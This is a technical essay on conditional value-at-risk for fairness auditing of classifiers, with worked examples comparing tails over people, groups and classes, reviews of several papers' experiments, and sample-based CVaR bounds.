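If a classifier is wrong about 40 people in 1,000, the worst tenth is 100 people, of whom 40 have a loss of 1 and 60 have a loss of 0, so the CVaR is 0.4. For error rates up to 10%, CVaR is ten times the error rate and ranks classifiers in the same order. Above 10%, it is always 1, so all classifiers tie. The deterministic classifier with the fewest errors therefore also has the lowest possible CVaR.

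With a zero-one loss, CVaR doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 4% of people. The first makes all its errors on a minority that is a tenth of the population, so it misclassifies 40% of that minority. The second misclassifies 4% of every group. Both have a CVaR of 0.4. *Fairness without demographics in repeated loss minimization* uses a looser measure that also needs only a minimum group share, and both classifiers would score 1 on it.

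Zhai and colleagues avoid the identity by using classifiers that choose their answers partly at random. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate, and no person gets a wrong answer from more than one of them. If the system picks one of the five at random for each prediction, nobody's expected loss is above 0.2, so the CVaR for the worst tenth is 0.2. A single model with the same accuracy has a CVaR of 1. The improvement is in expected losses. Nobody is certain to get a wrong answer before the draw, but about a tenth of people still get one after it.

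The identity need not hold when losses have several sizes, even without randomness. Suppose classifier C misses 40 of 1,000 Nursery applicants, all from the top rank, gives each of them one false rank, and is exact for everyone else. Classifier D misses nobody but adds one false rank for 400 applicants from the bottom rank. With the class weights from the experiment, C has 40 losses of 0.925 and D has 400 losses of 0.125. C has the lower average loss, 0.037 against 0.05, but its CVaR for the worst tenth is 0.37, nearly three times D's 0.125.

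But when no more than a tenth of people have any loss, CVaR over the worst tenth is again the average loss divided by the tail share. This is true of C, which is exact for 96% of applicants, so most of the people in its worst tenth have no loss. CVaR therefore ranks two classifiers this accurate in the same order as their average weighted loss. That order can still differ from a ranking by the number of errors, because a missed top-rank applicant adds more loss than a missed bottom-rank one. With two labels and a single answer, every weighted loss is 0 or 1 whatever the weights are, so the zero-one identity applies in full.

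### Is the worst tenth a group of people?

A more basic objection is that the people in the tail may have nothing in common except that the classifier did badly on them, sometimes only because their recorded labels were wrong. Wang and colleagues make this point about methods that look for the least advantaged group without demographic data. These methods may find a group that consists mainly of misclassified cases, and improving predictions for those cases may do little for communities that are actually disadvantaged.

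The bound can then be far above the loss of any identifiable group. For the classifier that is wrong about 4% of every group, CVaR is ten times each group's loss. *Fairness without demographics* describes a similar weakness in its own bound, which is tighter when losses vary much more between groups than within them.

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that predicts a number $Y$ as a multiple of an input $X$. For 85% of people, $X$ is positive and $Y$ is $X$ plus random noise. For the other 15%, $X$ is negative and $Y$ is exactly $-X$. The model with the lowest average error predicts $Y=X$, which fits the majority. Its average error is 1 for the minority and about 0.8 for the majority, where the error comes entirely from noise that no model could predict. At a tail share of 15%, the CVaR of the individual errors is about 1.9, almost double the minority's average. About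 three quarters of the people in that tail belong to the majority and are there because their noise was large.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. A child who loses a nursery place because of a terrible prediction has been harmed even if the classifier did well on all similar children, and the CVaR of individual losses measures that kind of harm. A low value also shows that no large group has a high average loss, but a high value is weak evidence that the classifier treats any particular group badly.

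### Averaging before taking the tail

To fix this, Duchi and colleagues average the loss over everyone with the same $X$, then take the CVaR of those averages. Averaging cancels out the noise and leaves the systematic differences. In their example, the worst 15% by this measure have an average loss of about 1.16, much closer to the minority's average of 1. The result can't be higher than the CVaR of individual losses, because it considers only groups that $X$ can define.

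The term "marginal" has two meanings in this literature. Duchi and colleagues use it for the version that averages first, while *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses "marginal CVaR" for the tail of individual losses.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, turned the idea into an audit of finished models. The auditor chooses attributes $Z$, such as age and race, and $\mu(Z)$ is the average loss of people who share those attributes. The worst-case subpopulation loss is then

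$$W_\beta=\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\big(\mu(Z)\big).$$

If $Z$ contains the model's whole input and the true label, the measure is the CVaR of individual losses, at least when the model is deterministic. If $Z$ is a single variable such as race, the measure compares a few familiar groups. Between these extremes, it includes combinations of variables that an auditor might not think to check. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, for example, a dosing model's errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone.

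The difficulty is that nobody observes $\mu(Z)$, since each person supplies only one loss. When human annotators produce the labels, the auditor could ask several of them about the same case and average, but most people's outcomes happen only once. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict a person's loss from $Z$. They divide the sample into several parts, set one aside, and fit the second model, $\hat\mu$, on the others. They also estimate a cutoff $\hat q$ above which a predicted loss belongs to the tail. On the $m$ people set aside, they compute

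$$\hat W=\min_\rho\left\{\rho+\frac{1}{(1-\beta)m}\sum_{i=1}^m\big(\hat\mu(Z_i)-\rho\big)_+\right\}+\frac{1}{(1-\beta)m}\sum_{i:\,\hat\mu(Z_i)\ge\hat q}\big(X_i-\hat\mu(Z_i)\big),$$

where $X_i$ is person $i$'s actual loss. They repeat this with each part set aside in turn and average the results.

The first term is the CVaR of the predicted losses. The second term corrects the first, using the actual losses of the people whom the second model placed in the tail. If the model predicted an average loss of 0.30 for these people and their actual average loss is 0.36, the correction adds about 0.06. Without the correction, the model's errors would carry over directly into the estimate.

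For a total sample of $n$ people, the 95% confidence interval is $\hat W\pm1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$. The variance $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sum of two parts, one from the spread of predicted losses above the cutoff and one from the spread of the corrections.

The interval's coverage only approaches 95% as the sample grows, so its guarantee is weaker than that of a distribution-free bound, which holds at any sample size. The proof also requires the second model's error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/3}$ and the values of $\mu(Z)$ to be spread smoothly around the edge of the tail. Attributes with only a few categories, like those in the Nursery data, don't meet the last condition. Li and colleagues also prove finite-sample results, but these contain an unspecified constant, so an auditor couldn't calculate a number from them directly.

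Li and colleagues' largest experiment used satellite images showing 62 types of land use, which models had to classify. Using only images from 2013 or earlier, they tried to predict which of four trained models would do best on images from 2016 to 2018. All four were about 60% accurate on the older images. Three had first been trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, came from a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The loss was cross-entropy, which grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

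| Model | Average loss, older images | Average loss, 2016–2018 | Average loss, Africa, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 | 31% |

On the older images, DenseNet IRM had a lower average loss than CLIP WiSE-FT. But CLIP WiSE-FT had the lower worst-case loss over subpopulations defined by place, year and cloud cover, and the gap grew as the tail share shrank. CLIP WiSE-FT also performed best on the later images. Two further comparisons each paired a CLIP-based model with an older model of nearly the same accuracy and average loss. For the worst tenth, the CLIP-based models had losses of 3.47 and 3.54, against 5.05 and 6.07 for the older models. They also had lower average losses on the later images, 2.85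 against 3.36 and 3.08 against 3.68.

These results are less impressive than they look, because Li and colleagues had raised CLIP WiSE-FT's average loss. It was originally 1.6 on the older images, so comparing plain averages would also have favored this model. They rescaled its confidence until its average loss matched that of the worst competing model, to test whether the tail alone could identify the more robust model. If the rescaling made the model less confident, it would also have removed some of its most extreme losses, which could explain part of its advantage in the tail. The accuracy figures for Africa are better evidence, since rescaling doesn't change which answer a model ranks first.

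Li and colleagues also applied the method to warfarin data from 4,788 patients. They suggested a tail share of 5%, about the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over, and compared four dosing models, using every recorded feature as an attribute. A simple linear model did as well as the more complex ones, but all four did badly in the tail, with losses up to six times the average.

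Averaging over attributes gives up part of what made CVaR attractive, because the guarantee now covers only groups that the chosen attributes can define. The two classifiers with an error rate of 4% show what an auditor can lose. At a tail share of 10%, the figures are:

| | All errors fall on a minority of 10% | Errors fall evenly on every group |
|---|---|---|
| Minority's average loss | 0.40 | 0.04 |
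| CVaR of individual losses | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Worst-case loss, attributes identify the minority | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Worst-case loss, attributes unrelated to the minority | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With good attributes, the measure separates the two classifiers, which the CVaR of individual losses can't do. With irrelevant attributes, it gives 0.04 for both, even though the first classifier gives wrong answers to 40% of the minority. An auditor who has some attributes can compute both measures from the same sample. If the CVaR of individual losses is much higher, the attributes leave a lot of the variation in loss unexplained, and that variation may be noise or come from an unrecorded group. Duchi and colleagues derive an upper bound that allows for such unmeasured differences, but it becomes looser the more strongly they affect the loss.

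## Is the tail taken over people, groups or classes?

Papers use the name CVaR for the tail of individual losses, the tail of group averages, the tail of losses within a single group, and the tail of the average losses of the true classes. The same predictions can give very different values for these four quantities.

Suppose a classifier answers yes or no for 1,000 people, in four groups of 250, and each wrong answer has a loss of 1. It is wrong about 10% of the people in groups A, B and C and 30% of those in group D, which makes 150 errors in all. The true answer is "yes" for 200 people, and 60 of the errors are among them. At a tail share of 25%, the figures are:

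| What the tail contains | CVaR |
|---|---|
| The worst quarter of all 1,000 people | 0.6 |
| The worst quarter of the people inside one group | 0.4 in A, B and C; 1.0 in D |
| The worst quarter of the groups, each at its average loss | 0.3 |
| The worst quarter by true class, each class at its average loss | 0.26 |

The worst 250 people include all 150 errors, so their average loss is 0.6. The worst quarter of group D is about 62 people, all misclassified, since D has 75 errors. When the tail is taken over the four groups, the worst quarter is group D, with an average loss of 0.3. The "yes" class also has an average loss of 0.3 (60 errors in 200 people), but it is only a fifth of the population, so it fills 200 of the 250 places in the tail. The "no" class fills the other 50 at its average loss of 0.11.

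Snell and colleagues computed CVaR inside each group in the Nursery experiment, so the tail for families with "inconvenient" finances contains only those families. That is the right choice for measuring the losses of a group's worst-off members. With a zero-one loss, though, group D would have a CVaR of 1.0 at any error rate of 25% or more, so an auditor comparing D's error rate with those of the other groups needs the group averages.

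If groups are weighted by size, the CVaR over groups can't exceed the CVaR over individuals at the same tail share, for the same reason that CVaR bounds the average loss of any large group.

Even if the CVaR inside every group is below some limit, the CVaR of the whole population can be above it. For example, two groups of equal size could each have a CVaR of 0.5 at a tail share of 20%. In one, a tenth of the people have a loss of 1 and the rest have none. In the other, everyone has a loss of 0.5. The worst fifth of the combined population then consists of the people with a loss of 1, who are 5% of everyone, and another 15% with a loss of 0.5, so the population's CVaR is 0.625.

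### From group averages to a single number

Williamson and Menon start from the average loss of each group, which they call its subgroup risk. If $L_s$ is the average loss of group $s$ and $w_s$ is the group's weight, normally its share of the population, then the overall average loss is $\sum_s w_sL_s$. They define a classifier as perfectly fair if $L_s$ is the same for every group. With a zero-one loss, this means equal error rates.

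Whether a classifier counts as fair under this definition depends heavily on the loss. The earlier nursery classifier, with equal miss rates in both groups, is perfectly fair under equal class weights, but not under the weights from the Nursery experiment, which give the two groups different average losses. Williamson and Menon assume that the loss captures everything that matters about a prediction apart from fairness, so any dispute about the class weights is also a dispute about whether the classifier is fair.

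Real classifiers are never perfectly fair, so Williamson and Menon measure how far the group losses deviate from one another and add this deviation to the average loss. They then propose seven axioms that a sensible way of combining group losses should satisfy.

| Axiom | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | Blending two sets of group losses gives a score no higher than the same blend of their scores | Otherwise an auditor could lower the score by splitting people into finer groups |
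| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every loss doubles the score | The unit of loss shouldn't affect which classifier is best |
| Monotonicity | If every group's loss stays the same or rises, the score doesn't fall | Harming a group should never count as an improvement |
| Lower semicontinuity | If a sequence of cases all score at most C, so does their limit | Avoids technical problems with limits |
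| Translation invariance | Adding C to every group's loss adds C to the score | The groups are no more unequal than before |
| Aversity | The score exceeds the average whenever the groups' losses differ | Inequality must carry a penalty |
| Law invariance | Only the losses and their weights matter, not which group has which loss | The identity of a group shouldn't affect the score |

Williamson and Menon think positive homogeneity is the only axiom that could be relaxed without causing problems. The first five axioms define what people in finance call a coherent risk measure, and CVaR satisfies all seven.

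Law invariance is the most debatable of them as a principle of fairness. If two groups of the same size swap losses, the score stays the same, even if one group has long been mistreated. Williamson and Menon let an auditor depart from this neutrality by choosing the group weights.

Applied to $n$ equally weighted groups, CVaR gives Williamson and Menon's training objective, which is convex if the groups' average losses are. The developer minimises

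$$\rho+\frac{1}{n(1-\beta)}\sum_s\big(L_s-\rho\big)_+$$

over $\rho$ and the model's parameters together. A group whose average loss is below ρ adds nothing to the sum, and a group above it adds its excess. For the four groups in the opening example, at a tail share of 25%, $n(1-\beta)$ is 1. Setting ρ to 0.1 gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, the loss of group D.

The tail share sets how much the better-off groups count. For the same four groups, the CVaR over groups is 0.3 at a tail share of 25%, 0.2 at 50% and 0.15 at 100%. As the tail share approaches zero, the objective becomes the largest group loss, which Williamson and Menon connect to John Rawls's maximin principle of judging a society by its worst-off members. At 100% it becomes the average, which they connect to John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who might turn out to be anyone. In the published version, they also cite a 2005 study of people's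 attitudes to utility and fairness, in which something between the two principles fitted the answers best.

Their training formula counts every group equally, whatever its size, so the result depends on the choice of groups. Suppose an auditor splits group A into five smaller groups, each with an error rate of 10%. The worst quarter is now two of eight groups, and the CVaR falls from 0.3 to 0.2 although no prediction has changed. Weighting groups by population share prevents this, because a finer division can then only raise the CVaR or leave it unchanged.

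With unequal weights, an auditor who gives one group more weight because it matters more can hide the losses of a group that fares worse. For example, if one group has a loss of 0.1 and a weight of 0.9, and another has a loss of 0.3 and a weight of 0.1, the second group can fill only two fifths of the tail at a tail share of 25%. The CVaR is then 0.18, well below the second group's loss of 0.3.

### What Williamson and Menon's experiments found

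Williamson and Menon trained linear classifiers on two datasets, an artificial one and Adult, a census dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected trait. They tried nine values of β, from 0.1 to 0.9, on 100 random 80/20 splits into training and test data. As β rose, the gap between the two groups' average losses shrank, but the average of the two losses grew. On a single split, suitable values of β gave a trade-off that compared well with those of an ordinary support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) and an earlier fairness method.

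Williamson and Menon present the results as charts. They note that they measured the gap with the smooth loss they used in training, not with actual errors, and that, unlike the rival method, they didn't focus on people whose true label is positive. An earlier version of the paper used measures closer to actual decisions: the error averaged over the two classes, and the gap between the groups' true positive rates (the share of positive cases that the classifier recognises). In that version too, accuracy fell and the gap shrank as β rose.

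Using only two groups is also a weak test of a measure meant for many groups. With equal weights, any tail share of 50% or less contains only the worse group, so the five settings from β = 0.5 to 0.9 all define the same objective. Any difference between their results must come from the fitting or tuning. Only the settings from 0.1 to 0.4 are compromises between the average and the maximum. At β = 0.1, for example, the worse group gets five ninths of the weight and the better group gets four ninths.

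Another experiment grouped people by a numerical feature with so many values that nearly everyone was in a separate group. CVaR over groups then becomes CVaR over individual losses, which is the average of the $k$ largest losses. Other researchers had already used this average to train robust classifiers. The classifier's scores for different people were closer together at β = 0.9 than at 0.1.

A developer who can't retrain a model can still aim at this target. Soen, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, in *Fair Wrapping for Black-box Predictions* (2022), adjust the probabilities that a finished classifier produces. If the classifier gives a probability $\eta$, the adjusted one is

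$$\frac{\eta^a}{\eta^a+(1-\eta)^a},$$

where a decision tree chooses the exponent $a$ from the person's features. An exponent of 1 changes nothing. With $\eta=0.8$, an exponent of 2 raises the probability to 0.94, an exponent of 0.5 lowers it to 0.67, and an exponent of −1 reverses it to 0.2. The tree can therefore make the classifier less confident about a group for which its confident answers are often wrong, while leaving its other predictions alone.

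### Closing a gap by making one group worse

Whether a change counts as an improvement can depend on whether it is judged by a deviation or a risk measure. Suppose two groups of equal size have average losses of 0.1 and 0.3. A developer could remove the gap by worsening the first group's predictions until both losses are 0.3, or by changing the classifier so that both are 0.28.

| Group losses | Gap | Average | Average plus twice the standard deviation | CVaR over groups, 50% tail | CVaR over groups, 80% tail |
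|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.28 and 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Moving from the first row to the second helps nobody, but it makes the classifier perfectly fair as measured by the gap and lowers the average plus twice the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.3. CVaR stays at 0.3 at a tail share of 50%, because the worst case is unchanged, and rises at 80%.

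The monotonicity axiom guarantees this. The measure based on standard deviation can violate that axiom, as the table shows. With two equal groups, this happens when the multiplier on the standard deviation is greater than 1. The measure is convex, although Williamson and Menon mistakenly write that it fails convexity.

Philosophers call the general problem levelling down. If equality is valuable in itself, then a change that increases equality by harming some people and helping nobody is an improvement in at least one respect, which many find hard to accept. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply this objection to fair classifiers in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. Most fairness methods try to equalise some rate across groups while losing as little accuracy as possible, often partly by worsening the rate for the group that had the better one. In cancer screening, that could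 mean missing more people who have cancer, with no benefit to anyone in the other group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object that such a change harms people arbitrarily where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine, and that it can stigmatise the disadvantaged group and weaken solidarity. It also does nothing about the inequalities that motivated the field. They add that it conflicts with many theories of distributive justice, including prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, and sufficientarianism, the view that everyone should have enough.

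A defender of equal rates can reply that some goods are competitive. If a nursery has a fixed number of places, more accurate predictions for one group may help its members take places from the other, so reducing that accuracy could help the other group. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only when worse performance for one group does nothing to improve performance for another. But a loss computed separately for each applicant doesn't show who took whose place, so an auditor can't tell from the losses alone whether their objection applies to the nursery.

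Losses of 0.1 and 0.3 show that the task allows a loss of 0.1 for some people, which is a reason to ask why the other group's loss is three times as large. At a tail share of 50%, CVaR is 0.3 for both the first row and the second, so it doesn't show the gap. An auditor should report each group's loss alongside CVaR.

A change can still lower CVaR while harming one group much more than it helps the other. From the first row to the third, the worse-off group's loss falls by 0.02 and the better-off group's rises by 0.18. This is not levelling down in the strict sense, because one group benefits. CVaR falls from 0.3 to 0.28 at a tail share of 50%, but it rises at any tail share above about 56%. Choosing the tail share therefore also means choosing how much one group may lose for the sake of another.

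*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) applies CVaR to the groups' fairness gaps, which makes it possible to test many groups at once. But these gaps are zero when all groups do equally badly, so the CVaR of the gaps doesn't protect against losses that are high for every group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend "levelling up" through minimum rate constraints, which set a level of performance that the classifier must reach for every group. With a maximum loss of 0.2, the classifier in the first row fails because of the second group, and making predictions worse for the first group can't help it pass. A classifier with losses of 0.1 and 0.2 passes even though its losses differ. Setting a fixed limit on the CVaR inside each group extends the same idea to the worst-treated members, although someone must justify the limit.

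### The worst classes

Xu and colleagues apply CVaR to true classes, such as diagnoses, instead of protected groups. They were concerned with rare classes, which classifiers often get wrong because errors on them hardly affect the average. A hospital may not know exactly how much more a missed rare cancer should count than a missed common condition, so Xu and colleagues take the worst case over a set of possible weights. Label CVaR is

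$$\max_q\sum_i q_i\,p_i\,R_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i q_ip_i=1,\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{1-\beta},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people in class $i$ and $R_i$ is the average loss in that class. Unlike the class weight μ, the multiplier $q_i$ scales every error in the class. The tail share is α in their notation, so the cap on each multiplier is 1/α.

The cap stops a class that is rarer than the tail share from dominating. Suppose 1% of patients have a rare cancer and the classifier misses 90% of them, while its error rate for everyone else is 10%. At a tail share of 10%, no multiplier can exceed 10, so the rare class has at most a tenth of the total weight. Label CVaR is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, far below the 0.9 miss rate for the rare cancer. The rare class can take all the weight and raise label CVaR to 0.9 only if the tail share is 1% or less. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on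 Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* uses the same kind of cap in its CVaR over groups, so a high loss in a small group can have little effect on that measure too.

Xu and colleagues also proposed a heterogeneous version, in which each class has its own tail share $\alpha_i$ and so its own cap of $1/\alpha_i$. If the rare cancer gets a tail share of 2% and everyone else keeps 10%, the cancer's multiplier can reach 50, which gives it half the total weight. The weighted loss is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Both versions can be written as a minimum, like ordinary CVaR, with each class's excess divided by its tail share, so a developer can train on them in the same way.

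To avoid choosing a separate tail share for every class, Xu and colleagues use the formula

$$\alpha_i=c\,\frac{p_i^{1/\kappa}}{\sum_jp_j^{1/\kappa}},$$

with $c$ between 0 and 1 and a positive parameter κ. For very large κ, every class has the same tail share, which gives ordinary label CVaR. At their default of κ = 1, $\alpha_i$ is just $c\,p_i$. Any class can then take all the weight, and the measure equals the average loss of the worst class, whatever $c$ is. The default therefore needs none of the machinery of CVaR, because it is a plain maximum.

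In their artificial data, even the most accurate possible classifier does poorly on the rare class. Each case has one feature $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the common class makes up 90% of cases, the probability of the rare class is $x^9$. The classifier with the fewest errors predicts the rare class only when this probability exceeds one half, which happens when $x$ is above about 0.93. It gets about 46% of the rare class wrong but only 2% of the common class, for an overall error rate of about 7%. Lowering the cutoff to about 0.81 makes both classes' error rates about 12%, and no classifier can make the higher of the two rates lower than that. The overall error rate rises to about 12% because the extra errors fall on the much larger class.

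Xu and colleagues trained logistic regression on 100,000 such cases at each of ten degrees of imbalance. Both versions of label CVaR produced a lower error rate for the worse class than either ordinary training or balanced training, which weights every class equally. The benefit was much smaller on Covertype, a standard dataset with seven types of forest cover, where they trained on 11,340 cases and tested on 565,892.

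| Training objective | Overall error rate | Error rate of the worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.328 | 0.511 |
| Equal weight for every class | 0.377 | 0.533 |
| Label CVaR | 0.338 | 0.504 |
| Heterogeneous label CVaR | 0.398 | 0.491 |

The heterogeneous version lowered the worst class's error rate by two percentage points and raised the overall rate by seven. For label CVaR, the effect on the overall rate is uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives the same worst-class rate of 0.504 but an overall rate of 0.406 instead of 0.338. A smaller tail share didn't reliably lower the worst-class rate. At 1%, that rate was 0.547, higher than with ordinary training. Training minimised a smooth substitute for the error rate, so improving the objective didn't necessarily reduce errors.

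Neither version accounts for protected groups. In the opening example, label CVaR would still be 0.26 if the 150 errors were spread evenly across all four groups, as long as the numbers of wrong "yes" and "no" cases stayed the same.

### Groups within classes

Checking one protected trait at a time can miss people who are disadvantaged by a combination of traits. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and a classifier misclassifies 40% of Black women, 40% of white men and nobody else. The error rate is 20% for each sex and each race, so CVaR over the sexes or over the races is 0.2 at any tail share. CVaR over the four combinations is 0.4 at a tail share of 50% or less.

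Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, handle overlapping groups by forming such combinations, and they also separate people by true class. Their method first computes a risk for each combination of class and group from individual losses, then combines these risks across the groups within each class, and finally combines the results across classes. A developer can choose a different risk measure for each step, and if all of them are coherent, the combined measure is too.

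CVaR would qualify at every step, but Dentcheva and Tian's experiments use another coherent measure, the mean plus upper semideviation. It adds to the average a multiple κ of how far losses exceed that average. For two groups, it is

$$w_1L_1+w_2L_2+\kappa\,w_1w_2\,|L_1-L_2|,\qquad 0\le\kappa\le1.$$

For two groups of equal size with losses of 0.1 and 0.3, and κ = 1, this gives 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. Raising the lower loss to 0.3 removes the penalty of 0.05 but adds 0.1 to the average, so the total rises to 0.3. The measure therefore penalises a gap directly without rewarding levelling down, and limiting κ to at most 1 ensures this for groups of any size.

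Suppose these two groups make up one class, and both groups in a second class of the same size have a loss of 0.05. The results for the classes are 0.25 and 0.05. If κ is 0.5 in the last step, the final figure is 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.175, compared with a plain average loss of 0.125.

Comparing groups within a class also removes the effect of the class mix. Dentcheva and Tian call a classifier fair if, among people with the same true class, predictions have the same distribution in every group. The nursery classifier with equal miss rates meets this definition for any class weights.

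Dentcheva and Tian tested their classifier on Adult with three racial groups, training on 14,000 people and testing on 6,000 in each of 100 runs. They divided the lowest group's true positive rate by the highest group's, so a ratio of 1 means the groups' rates are equal. The ratio was 0.876 for their classifier and 0.743 for a support vector machine. When they changed the recorded race of 20% of the people in the training data, their classifier's ratio fell only to 0.874.

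In a second experiment, Dentcheva and Tian trained models on people in California to predict public health insurance coverage, and tested them in eight states, including California. With ten groups formed from sex and race, the average ratio was 0.665 for their classifier and 0.565 for the support vector machine. Three methods that directly constrain the groups' rates scored between 0.530 and 0.563, no better than using no fairness method. Dentcheva and Tian suggest that these methods overfit, because some groups had very few positive cases. Their classifier matched the support vector machine's average F1, a measure of accuracy on positive cases, but did worse in Florida, Georgia and Texas.

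The low ratios for ten groups probably exaggerate the inequality. Each test sample had 5,000 people, so the smallest groups had few positive cases, and the lowest and highest of ten noisy rates will differ even if the classifier is fair. Dentcheva and Tian also tested whether the true positive rates were equal. The test rejected equality in 8.0% of cases for the support vector machine and 6.4% for their classifier, compared with about 5% expected for a fair classifier.

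They then varied κ separately at the last two steps. On Adult, raising κ from 0 to 1 in the step that combines groups increased the ratio for the sexes from 0.851 to 0.950. On the insurance data, the same change had almost no effect, but raising κ in the step that combines classes more than halved the inequality between racial groups' true positive rates, as measured by the Gini index. This may be because balancing the classes raises true positive rates for all groups. If two groups' rates rise from 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.8, the gap between them is still 0.1, but the ratio improves from 0.83 to 0.88.

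Dentcheva and Tian also checked whether making group averages more equal left some people in each group worse off. They used an index of how unevenly correct and incorrect predictions are spread across a group's members. Compared with the support vector machine, their classifier reduced this unevenness by 3% to 6% on Adult and by about 10% on the insurance data. The methods that directly constrain group rates increased it slightly in every setting.

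## How can a tail loss be bounded from a limited sample?

An auditor has to estimate the average loss in the tail, whether it consists of people, groups or classes, from a sample that may by chance contain too few of the worst cases. In Quantile Risk Control, a method from Snell and colleagues, the auditor assumes that the population is worse than the sample by a calculated margin and assigns the largest possible loss to the cases that may be missing.

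Suppose an auditor has a sample of 500 applicants from one group in the Nursery data. The classifier gave 475 of them exactly the right rank. The other 25 belong in the top rank, but the classifier listed one wrong rank for each of them instead. With the class weights from the experiment, the sample has 475 losses of 0 and 25 losses of 0.925. The worst tenth is 50 people, so the sample's CVaR at β = 0.9 is 25 × 0.925 / 50, or about 0.46.

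### From sorted losses to a bound

The auditor sorts the losses from smallest to largest, $X_{(1)}\le\dots\le X_{(n)}$, and then needs limits $b_1\le\dots\le b_n$ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$F(X_{(i)})\ge b_i\quad\text{for every } i \text{ at once.}$$

Here $F(X_{(i)})$ is the share of the population whose loss is no larger than the $i$-th smallest loss in the sample. The auditor can choose the limits without knowing $F$. If losses vary continuously, a random person's $F(X)$ is their position in the population's ranking, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The $n$ values $F(X_{(i)})$ therefore behave like $n$ uniform random numbers sorted by size, $U_{(1)}\le\dots\le U_{(n)}$, whatever the distribution of losses. Ties, which are common in the Nursery data, can only make these values larger, so the same limits remain valid.

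The simplest limits come from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the population at or below any loss is nowhere lower than the sample's share minus

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the same margin as in Hoeffding's bound on the average. With 500 people and δ = 0.05, it is 0.0547, so the auditor subtracts about 5.5 percentage points from every share.

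| Loss | Share of the sample at or below it | Lower limit for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 89.5% |
| 0.925 | 100% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The sample doesn't limit the losses of the remaining 5.5% of the population. No loss can exceed 1, so the auditor sets all of them to 1. The classifier may never produce a prediction that bad, but ruling it out would lower the bound only slightly, because a top-rank applicant could still have a loss of 0.95 even if the software capped every set at two ranks.

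Reading the completed distribution in the other direction gives an upper bound on every quantile. In the example, the bound is 0 up to the level 0.895, 0.925 from there to 0.945, and 1 above that. The CVaR bound averages these values from 0.9 to 1:

$$\frac{0.0453\times0.925+0.0547\times1}{0.1}\approx0.97.$$

In terms of people, the calculation takes the 50 applicants in the sample's tail, keeps the 23 with the largest losses, and replaces the other 27 with imaginary applicants whose loss is 1. For any sample and any set of limits, the bound is

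$$\frac{1}{1-\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}X_{(i)}\Big[\max(b_i,\beta)-\max(b_{i-1},\beta)\Big],$$

with $b_0=0$, $b_{n+1}=1$ and $X_{(n+1)}=1$, the maximum loss.

The proof that this works is short. Let $G$ be the completed distribution, and suppose that $F(x)\ge G(x)$ for every $x$. If $G$ has reached a level $p$ at some loss $x$, then $F$ has reached it there too. The smallest loss at which $F$ reaches $p$ is therefore no larger than the smallest loss at which $G$ does, so

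$$F^{-1}(p)\le G^{-1}(p)\quad\text{for every } p.$$

CVaR averages these quantiles with nonnegative weights, so the CVaR of $F$ is at most the CVaR of $G$. The same is true of the mean, VaR and any other such weighted average of quantiles.

All the bounds hold at once unless $F$ falls below $G$ somewhere, which happens with probability at most δ. The auditor in the example can therefore also report that the average loss is at most 0.10 and that VaR at β = 0.9 is at most 0.925, without increasing the probability of error. The auditor can also choose β after looking at the losses.

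### A sample with no losses

Now suppose the classifier made no errors on the 500 applicants. The DKW limits still allow for up to 5.5% of the population to have a loss of 1. These people would make up 55% of the worst tenth, so the CVaR bound is 0.55.

This is far too cautious. If 5.5% of applicants really had a loss of 1, the chance that a random sample of 500 would include none of them is less than one in a trillion. The auditor wanted a failure probability of one in twenty. The largest share $q$ of people with a loss that is still compatible with that solves $(1-q)^{500}=0.05$, which gives

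$$q=1-0.05^{1/500}\approx0.006.$$

Dividing by the tail share of 0.1 gives a CVaR of about 0.06. No valid rule can give a smaller figure for an all-zero sample. If a rule did, its figure would be too low for some population in which slightly fewer than 0.6% of people have a loss of 1 and the true CVaR is just under 0.06. More than 5% of samples from that population would contain no loss, and the rule would be wrong on all of them.

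The DKW limits, which form a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) band, do badly here because they use the same margin at every rank. Among 500 sorted uniform random numbers, the standard deviation is about 0.022 for the middle one but about 0.002 for the largest. A margin of 0.055 is therefore about two and a half standard deviations for the middle number and about 27 for the largest.

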